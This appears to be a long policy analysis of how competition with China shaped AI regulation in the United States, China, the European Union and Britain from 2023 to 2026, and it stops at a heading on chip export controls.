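Many American politicians think regulation slows AI development, just as precautions slow a team in one of these models. Since January 2025, the federal government has removed AI rules and tried to stop states from writing their own, largely with the stated aim of staying ahead of China. But fear of China has also led to new rules, and some of the best-known changes had other causes.

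### From reporting duties to "dominance"

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed the first federal duties on developers of frontier models. It used a Korean War-era law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they were protecting its weights, and what their safety tests had found. Companies did not need permission to release a model. The order did not name China, but it directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. In private, Biden's officials talked about China constantly. Axios journalists who had interviewed them wrote in January 2025 that each decision was aimed at stopping China from getting ahead in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

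Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also called for AI systems free from ideological bias. Neither the platform's promise nor the new order mentioned China, but defenders of the policy did. After DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

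At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told foreign leaders that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned them against working with authoritarian regimes and accused some of those regimes of stealing AI and using it for spying and propaganda, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

The July 2025 action plan made the race official policy. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's web page about it, begins with "a race to achieve global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Under the plan, agencies were to look for regulations that held AI back, review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also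 test frontier models for national security risks, and federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. Even so, Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts as dissatisfied because the administration was letting Nvidia resume some chip sales to China.

### The fight over state laws

With few federal rules left to remove, opponents of AI regulation turned to state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without this moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, had said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On 1 July the Senate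 voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it, and some senators did not want to override state laws that protected children online or stopped companies from imitating musicians' voices.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

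Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. One reason given in the order was that the country was in a race with adversaries and its companies could not win under cumbersome regulation. Another, unrelated to China, was that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might push companies to make their models give false answers. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against that law by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

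An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the states kept legislating. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. As a concession to defenders of state laws, it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections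 for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI. By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

### Security concerns return in 2026

By then the administration had changed its mind about one kind of security rule. The newest models had become good enough at finding software flaws to alarm some officials. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate between those who feared faster cyberattacks and those who wanted to keep regulation light.

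The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers may then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order forbids turning this into a compulsory licence (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*). *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) is right about the change in attitude, but the order is still weaker in law than the Biden order that Trump revoked, which made reporting compulsory for developers.

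Competition with China shaped the final text of Trump's executive order on collaboration with AI developers. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it would make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The draft gave the government 90 days with each model, some people in the industry pushed for 14, and the White House settled on 30, according to China National Defense News, a Chinese military newspaper.

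If the American lead is about seven months, a 90-day wait before release would use up more than two-fifths of it, and a 30-day wait about a seventh. But the delay does not grow with each model, because while officials test one model, its developer can use it in research and train the next. A company therefore loses some sales and publicity during a short review, but the country's lead in developing the technology shrinks by much less than those fractions suggest.

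Officials circulated a stronger proposal, a draft order for a self-regulatory body like the one American stockbrokers have, to cover developers of the most advanced models. The order had stalled by the time The Information published *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### The September debate

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a warning that AI could end the world if it grew out of control, which went viral. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of a coordinated slowdown, and on 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported one too, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Sacks and others accused Coxon of coordinating with non-profit groups that want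 government controls on AI, but Coxon said he had acted on his own.

Trump replied the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" describing things that he said would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also said winning would help address the risks. This is the most serious part of his reply, because a country that is ahead can study a dangerous ability before its rivals have it. He did not say how the United States would use its lead to address the risks.

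China National Defense News cites polls from before June in which about 70% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. These answers show broad support for rules in principle, though people might answer differently if they believed the rules would mean losing to China. AI had also become an election issue because of data centres, which many communities blamed for higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland.

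None of this produced a law. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

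### Is deregulation a good bet?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the thinking behind these policies the "regulation sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up AI safeguards to win the race. He sums up the plan as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it can work only if a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first adds more to a country's security than lightly regulated AI takes away. Abiri rejects all three premises and concludes that rivals who each deregulate to get ahead will all end up less safe.

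His main evidence that leads do not last comes from Arena, the evaluator that asks users to choose between two models' answers. Abiri cites Stanford's finding that the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7% higher in February 2025, thirteen months later. Like other percentage gaps, these depend on where the scale starts, but they can be converted into a win rate. On a scale of this type, a model that is d points ahead wins a share of comparisons equal to

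1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If the leading model has about 1,300 points, the gap narrowed from about 111 points to about 22. Users would prefer the American model about 65% of the time with the first gap and 53% with the second.

Abiri also cites two standard tests on which the gap fell during 2024, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on general knowledge and from 24.3 to 1.6 on mathematics. These results are weaker evidence, because the best models were close to full marks and the tests were too easy to separate them. February 2025 was also an unusually good moment for China, just after the release of R1. China's lag, measured in months, has not disappeared since.

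American companies have stayed ahead by making new advances about as fast as Chinese companies matched the old ones, though Abiri is right that no single American advance stays exclusive for long. He notes that the price of using a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) in under two years. This does not contradict the American lead, because falling costs make it cheaper both to catch up with last year's model and to run the leader's next one.

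The United States' continued lead over China is a poor argument for deregulation. The country was ahead while Biden's AI order was in force and stayed ahead by a similar margin after Trump revoked it. The comparison is inconclusive because chip supplies and much else changed at the same time, but it gives no sign that revoking the order lengthened the lead.

Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can push companies to invent. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but both also received generous government support, so the example shows less than he suggests. A research review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, claims only that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Galasso and Luo's finding that patents for medical implants fell shows that other rules can slow invention a good deal.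 Biden's reporting duty probably placed little burden on developers, whereas proving a model safe before release could take months.

Abiri argues that lightly regulated AI makes cyberattacks and propaganda easier in the near term and could later help small groups build biological weapons. In the long run, he argues, a race could lead companies to deploy AGI that nobody can control. But he treats all regulation alike. Removing a duty to test models for biological dangers could make a country less secure, but overriding Colorado's discrimination law would not help anyone build a weapon. A testing requirement that applies only to American developers also does not reduce the risk from a Chinese model that anyone can download.

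Abiri concedes that even a temporary lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive benefit. In cyber defence, a lead of a few months may bring such a benefit, because whoever has the better model first can repair software before others learn how to attack it. The June order relies on this by letting selected partners use new models early to protect critical infrastructure. A short lead can therefore improve security, contrary to one of his premises, but here it does so through controlled release, which supports his view that governance and security go together.

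### The best case for light rules

The strongest argument against American AI safety rules is that they could leave more people using less safe AI. If the rules delay American models or make them more expensive, some customers will switch to Chinese open models, whose safeguards they can remove. This could happen because Chinese models are already much cheaper. Sacks says that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Washington would then have at least some influence over the companies that supplied the technology.

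Advocates also object to having fifty sets of state rules. In 2025 Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow innovation. A large company can pay lawyers to follow every state's laws, but a start-up often cannot. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made a different argument. He called the belief in imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". If he were right, precautions against AGI would be a waste of money. His claim looks less plausible now, and the administration he advised has since proclaimed the era of super intelligence.

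The argument about customers is strong against rules that noticeably raise prices or delay products, but weak against a duty to report stolen weights, which few customers would notice. The complaint about a patchwork is a good reason to replace fifty state rules with one federal rule. The 2025 moratorium was hard to defend on that basis because it would have removed the state rules without providing a federal one. The Obernolte-Trahan draft fits the patchwork argument much better.

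### What did the rivalry cause?

The change of party explains the turn to deregulation better than fear of China does. Biden's officials were at least as worried about China as Trump's, but they responded with reporting requirements for developers and, from October 2022, with chip controls, which The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces to a growing focus on what China might do if it reached AGI first. Trump's officials used the same rivalry to justify removing rules, though China was a similar competitor in late 2024 and early 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order before R1 existed, citing free speech and innovation.

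Companies have also pushed the race argument. Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. The article describes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, telling senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

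The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says opponents used the arms race argument against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of competition laws and a bill on AI accountability. Most of those measures had little to do with who builds the best model, and companies would probably have opposed them even without a Chinese rival. According to a critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies, so talk of China can help a company that is mainly worried about an American competitor.

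These examples show what companies argued, but they are weaker evidence of whether the argument worked. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them. A year later he signed the milder law that is now in force. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium's supporters also invoked China, but they lost by 99 votes to 1. In that vote, the China argument mattered less than states' interest in keeping their own powers, which divided Republicans.

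Companies have also used China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight chip controls to keep China from catching up, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Political spending may matter more than the arguments. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The critics also have backers with their own views. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's China policy.

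The laboratories' lobbying does not easily explain the September debate. The heads of four leading companies said they would support a coordinated slowdown, and the president refused. The executives may have expected him to refuse and risked little by asking. Investors and chipmakers, several with close ties to the White House, also had their own reasons to want growth. But Trump had been saying for more than a year that the country must beat China, and he probably believes it, since he kept saying it after the most prominent developers had stopped asking for speed.

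The rivalry with China has most clearly affected the details of rules the government already wanted. The June order was a response to worries about cyberattacks, but Trump withdrew the first version over concerns about competitiveness and signed one that developers can choose not to follow. The rivalry also gave his party a patriotic reason for a policy it would probably have preferred anyway.

### Rules written because of China

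Some domestic rules exist mainly because of China. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or restricts transfers of large amounts of Americans' health, financial and location data to China and five other countries. Biden ordered the rule in 2024, partly because rivals could use the data to develop AI, and the Trump administration kept it. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in January 2025, within days of the app becoming popular, and other states followed. Both parties have readily supported such measures.

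The American AI rules prompted by competition with China all restrict what China can get or what Chinese companies can supply. Rules about what American companies may build have been much harder to enact, even when the danger is the same. A criminal can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a developer can lose control of either. Fear of a rival therefore seems to lead reliably to rules about foreigners, but not to rules about safety at home.

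Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which will show how much AI rules depend on the party in power. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto a bill, and he can make his argument about China as easily as before. If Congress passes a strong standard while Chinese models are still only months behind, that would be good evidence that American politics did more than the race itself to keep the earlier rules so light.

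## How has the rivalry shaped AI rules in China and Europe?

China had already had binding rules on generative AI for seventeen months when David Sacks complained in January 2025 that Biden had burdened American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that the belief that China neglects AI safety is wrong and gives Americans an excuse for a race to the bottom. Tse is right that China regulates AI, but many of its binding rules govern what chatbots may tell the Chinese public and do little about some of the dangers that worry security officials in Washington.

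### What Chinese companies must do

China has no single AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a collection of laws, regulations and compulsory standards for different kinds of AI. The first regulation specifically for generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content, took effect on 15 August 2023 and applies to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites people to subvert the state. If a service could shape public opinion, which in practice covers most public chatbots, the company must also assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

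A 2024 technical standard explains how to do the assessment. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some permitted questions are about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions. Many companies can meet these requirements, since the CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

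Companies that skip the filing risk having the CAC take their services down, especially those with many users or illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores must check that a service complies before they list it. Prosecutors also brought a criminal case against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content the app generated.

Since September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data. Enforcement became stricter in 2026 because of these labelling duties and new rules for particular industries, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, one of China's main security statutes, took effect on 1 January 2026 and added an article on AI. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting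 safe AI development* (2025) presents the change as support for research and protection against risk. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, notes that the article created no new legal requirements.

Two sets of rules from April 2026 require more. The first requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start, and some high-risk projects also need a separate expert review. The second, in force since July, covers companion services that offer continuous emotional interaction. A service must have a security assessment once it reaches a million registered users, and companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

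Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes China's approach as "small-incision", meaning that regulators write a narrow rule for each new product or danger. China has not passed the comprehensive AI law that many people expected in 2024. Three groups of legal scholars have since published model laws. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing a comprehensive law because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

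### Where competition changed the Chinese rules

The clearest case of loosening came early, when the CAC revised its draft rules of April 2023. The draft, published while Chinese companies were hurrying to compete with ChatGPT, would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and given them three months to stop a model from repeating forbidden content. The final version, published that July, requires only effective measures to improve the data, has no three-month deadline, and exempts research and products that the public cannot use. A wish to catch up with American companies probably contributed to these changes. Officials also had a practical reason to drop the accuracy guarantee, because no developer could make one for billions of pages.

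The companion rules changed in a similar way, for reasons that had little to do with the United States. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final text instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Officials also exempted tutoring and office tools. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* attributes the loosening to the difficulty of applying the draft on a large scale. The same revision made the protections for children stricter, which a general wish to help the industry would not explain.

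Rivalry has tightened the rules about suppliers. In 2023 the American chipmaker Micron failed a Chinese security review, and operators of critical infrastructure can no longer buy its products. An operator that uses equipment without the necessary approval faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law it must also "eliminate impacts on national security", according to Linklaters' *China’s 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*. In October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls that would keep valuable AI technology from a rival.

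According to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, "local-first" has become the governing principle for public AI services. Preferring local services reduces dependence on American companies and makes chatbots easier for Chinese authorities to censor, so it serves both the rivalry and political control.

Political control explains the content tests and filing duties much better than rivalry does. These requirements take up Chinese developers' time and money but do nothing to slow American competitors. They also continue a policy that dates to at least March 2022, when China began regulating recommendation algorithms, before ChatGPT existed and before Washington imposed its main chip controls. The state's interest is also evident in a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry, which has a category for "sensitive politics" that covers territorial claims, history and major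 national policies.

### The rule that China has not written

The CAC's filing duty covers services inside China but does not stop companies from publishing a model's weights worldwide. Because publication is irreversible, this is the largest gap in Chinese security rules, though Beijing could close it at any time. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not regard the release of Kimi K3 or its predecessors as an unacceptable risk.

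Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks Beijing can easily see the benefits of open models, which spread Chinese technology, undercut American prices and attract investors to start-ups. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using AI, because anyone trying to reach many people in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance. The best models also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A serious cyberattack or a biological danger could change officials' minds, but they might respond by requiring developers to filter training data or strengthen their models' refusals instead of banning open weights.

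Beijing may also be counting on being behind the United States in AI. If advanced AI starts to behave dangerously, American developers will probably see it first, and Chinese officials could then block the next open release. That is a reason to wait before imposing rules, but the warning would come only a few months ahead, and blocking a release would not affect model weights already published. American companies might also withhold what they had seen.

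Competition has probably weakened Chinese policy more here than anywhere else, though Webster cautions against treating the question as settled. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping encouraged open source, but he also said AI must stay secure and controllable and called for better measures against loss of control. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so such a demand can refer to a hacker, a rogue AI system or a political rumour.

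Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in an official Chinese framework from September 2025. Its successor, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards. It warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that its pace and direction might escape human foresight and control. The same document calls innovation the first priority in a sentence that also gives development and security equal weight.

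The framework is voluntary. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Developers have shown some signs of caution, such as the staged release of GLM-5.3 that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September. But China uses binding law to control chatbots' political content and mostly advice to address their hacking abilities, almost the reverse of what an outsider worried about frontier models would want.

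### China's offer to other governments

Abroad, Chinese diplomats say more about access to AI than about control of it. China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and, in 2024, a plan to help poorer countries build their AI skills. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the same subject, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

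Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement was signed on 16 July 2026 in the presence of UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The 29 signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States or the European Union. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. The foreign ministry told Xinhua that there were 38 founding members by then.

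Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement, which limits WAICO to civilian AI. Members are to match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, share skills, support open source, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort its aims.

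The council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founders ratify, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision. But the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could begin with only three members. Magliveras warns that its future will be in doubt if few others join.

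WAICO has a chance to set AI rules partly because the UN has done little to regulate AI. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in July 2026. Neither can make binding law, and nobody there is discussing a treaty. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO did agree on binding rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its own discussions.

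### A public good or a commercial weapon?

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a way to help countries that might otherwise miss out on the AI boom. After the ratification, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised practical help for the Global South and a fairer system of governance. Officials had earlier called WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN, which would remain the "main channel", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. They also stress that each country could develop AI in its own way. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese institute that contrasts this openness with American export controls and exclusive groups of allies.

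Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see the same diplomacy as a commercial threat. Most countries have not yet decided what they will require of AI products. If they copy Chinese standards, Chinese companies will already comply, while American ones will face extra costs and political dilemmas, such as whether to sell a model that avoids subjects a government dislikes. Cheap open models could help establish the standards before anyone formally adopts them. Wong and Fedasiuk add that China gains in reputation even if its proposals are mostly for show.

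Both accounts can be true, since a government can help poorer countries and win customers at the same time. The agreement supports some of what officials say, because it is voluntary, civilian and open to everyone. It also gives WAICO the job of coordinating technical standards, which worries Wong and Fedasiuk. But the danger they describe has hardly begun, because WAICO has barely started work. Most of its founders would have bought cheap Chinese models anyway, and low prices seem likely to spread Chinese technology faster than WAICO can.

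Their advice is stronger than their forecast. They want the United States to join international bodies and influence the rules instead of treating every body as a threat to its sovereignty. This would take little effort and be useful even if China's motives were entirely generous. The Trump administration has so far done the opposite. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The absence of the United States has probably helped China's standing at the UN as much as any Chinese proposal has.

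### Europe's early law and its delay

Unlike China, the European Union wrote a single law for nearly every use of AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of a medical device, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

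Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models to the bill before passing it. The chapter presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2 Thinking would fall below this threshold, but the Commission can also designate models below it as posing a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. These duties are the closest the Act comes to security-focused governance.

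The duties were to start in stages, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them through a package of amendments called the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

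| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
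| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus therefore both loosened and tightened the Act. It simplified smaller companies' duties but added the new bans and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

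### Why did Europe delay?

Unfinished standards best explain which rules were postponed. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law, and without one it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" requires. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

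The Commission's original proposal followed this reasoning closely. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Systems inside products would have had twelve months, with a final deadline of August 2028. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* called the proposal "practical optimisation" rather than deregulation. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and kept only the final deadlines. This gave companies certainty, but they will now get the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

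Much of the political support for the omnibus came from concern about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Supporters of the omnibus used his language of simplification and lighter burdens. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism suggests that competitiveness was not Parliament's first priority, since otherwise it would have cut the duties instead of mostly postponing them.

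Companies got only part of the delay they lobbied for. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed one for high-risk systems only. Lobbying probably worked best where officials could justify a delay by pointing to missing standards.

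American pressure was highly visible, but it changed the text less. In August 2025, six months after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. The general-purpose chapter applies mostly to American developers, so a concession to Washington should have appeared there. But its duties stayed in place, and the Commission's power to fine developers began on schedule in August 2026. The pressure may still have made officials privately more cautious about using that power.

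In the week of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to help people sue over harm from AI, because governments were unlikely to agree on it. The Commission must have prepared its programme before he spoke, so the withdrawal was probably not a concession to him, despite the timing. It matters because, within eighteen months, Europe had weakened both its advance rules and liability, the obvious fallback for a government that waits to regulate.

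### Britain's middle course

Britain has relied on testing instead of a broad AI law. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but then repeatedly postponed the bill. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security.

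Three days later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and leave out bias and free speech. Both decisions brought Britain closer to Washington when it wanted American investment and a trade deal. Britain has given up a legal duty for now, but the institute kept its staff and its access to new models, so it can still find out whether such a duty is necessary. Its joint study of Kimi K3 shows that it still does serious testing. Britain also remained willing to deal with China, and the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025.

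### Does rivalry always weaken rules?

If competition for AI leadership determined AI rules, every government would have removed the rules that slowed its own developers and added no new ones. The table compares that prediction with what happened.

| Government | If rivalry always weakened rules | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| China | Drop the filing duty and content tests | Softened the 2023 draft and allowed open weights, but kept filing and added labelling and companion rules |
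| European Union | Suspend the duties on European companies and add no bans | Delayed high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, kept the general-purpose duties and added bans |
| Britain | Abandon both its bill and its testing | Postponed the bill and kept the testing |
| United States | Remove federal rules and add none | Removed reporting duties, then added voluntary tests and restrictions on Chinese access to data |

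The prediction fails in all four cases, although each government did loosen or postpone something. Rules tended to survive when they served a purpose that leaders valued for its own sake, such as political control in Beijing or protecting children in both China and Europe. General duties on business were easier to postpone. This explanation is tentative because there are only four cases, and it is easy to infer that leaders valued a rule from the fact that it survived.

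Europe is also a weaker test than it looks. It has few frontier developers apart from Mistral, so strict duties for the largest models place little burden on European industry. A government that wanted to help its own companies compete with American ones might keep exactly those duties and relax the rules on hospitals, banks and manufacturers that use AI. The general-purpose chapter might have been harder to keep if OpenAI were a European company.

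The European case is more informative about timing. Lawmakers set the duties for high-risk AI systems before anyone had written the standards that would explain them, and correcting the dates took eight months and a new law. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance earlier than their slower competitors, which gives all companies a reason to wait next time. Chinese regulators can revise a narrow measure much faster, but that includes tightening it, and no independent court or elected opposition can stop them.

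## Have controls on chips and AI technology come in time to matter?

The timing of export controls is easier to judge than that of most other security rules. The United States imposed its first broad limits on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several later revisions closed gaps that companies or journalists had already found. The dates show how long Washington took to close each gap and, in a few cases, what Chinese developers did in the meantime.

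### How a chip control works

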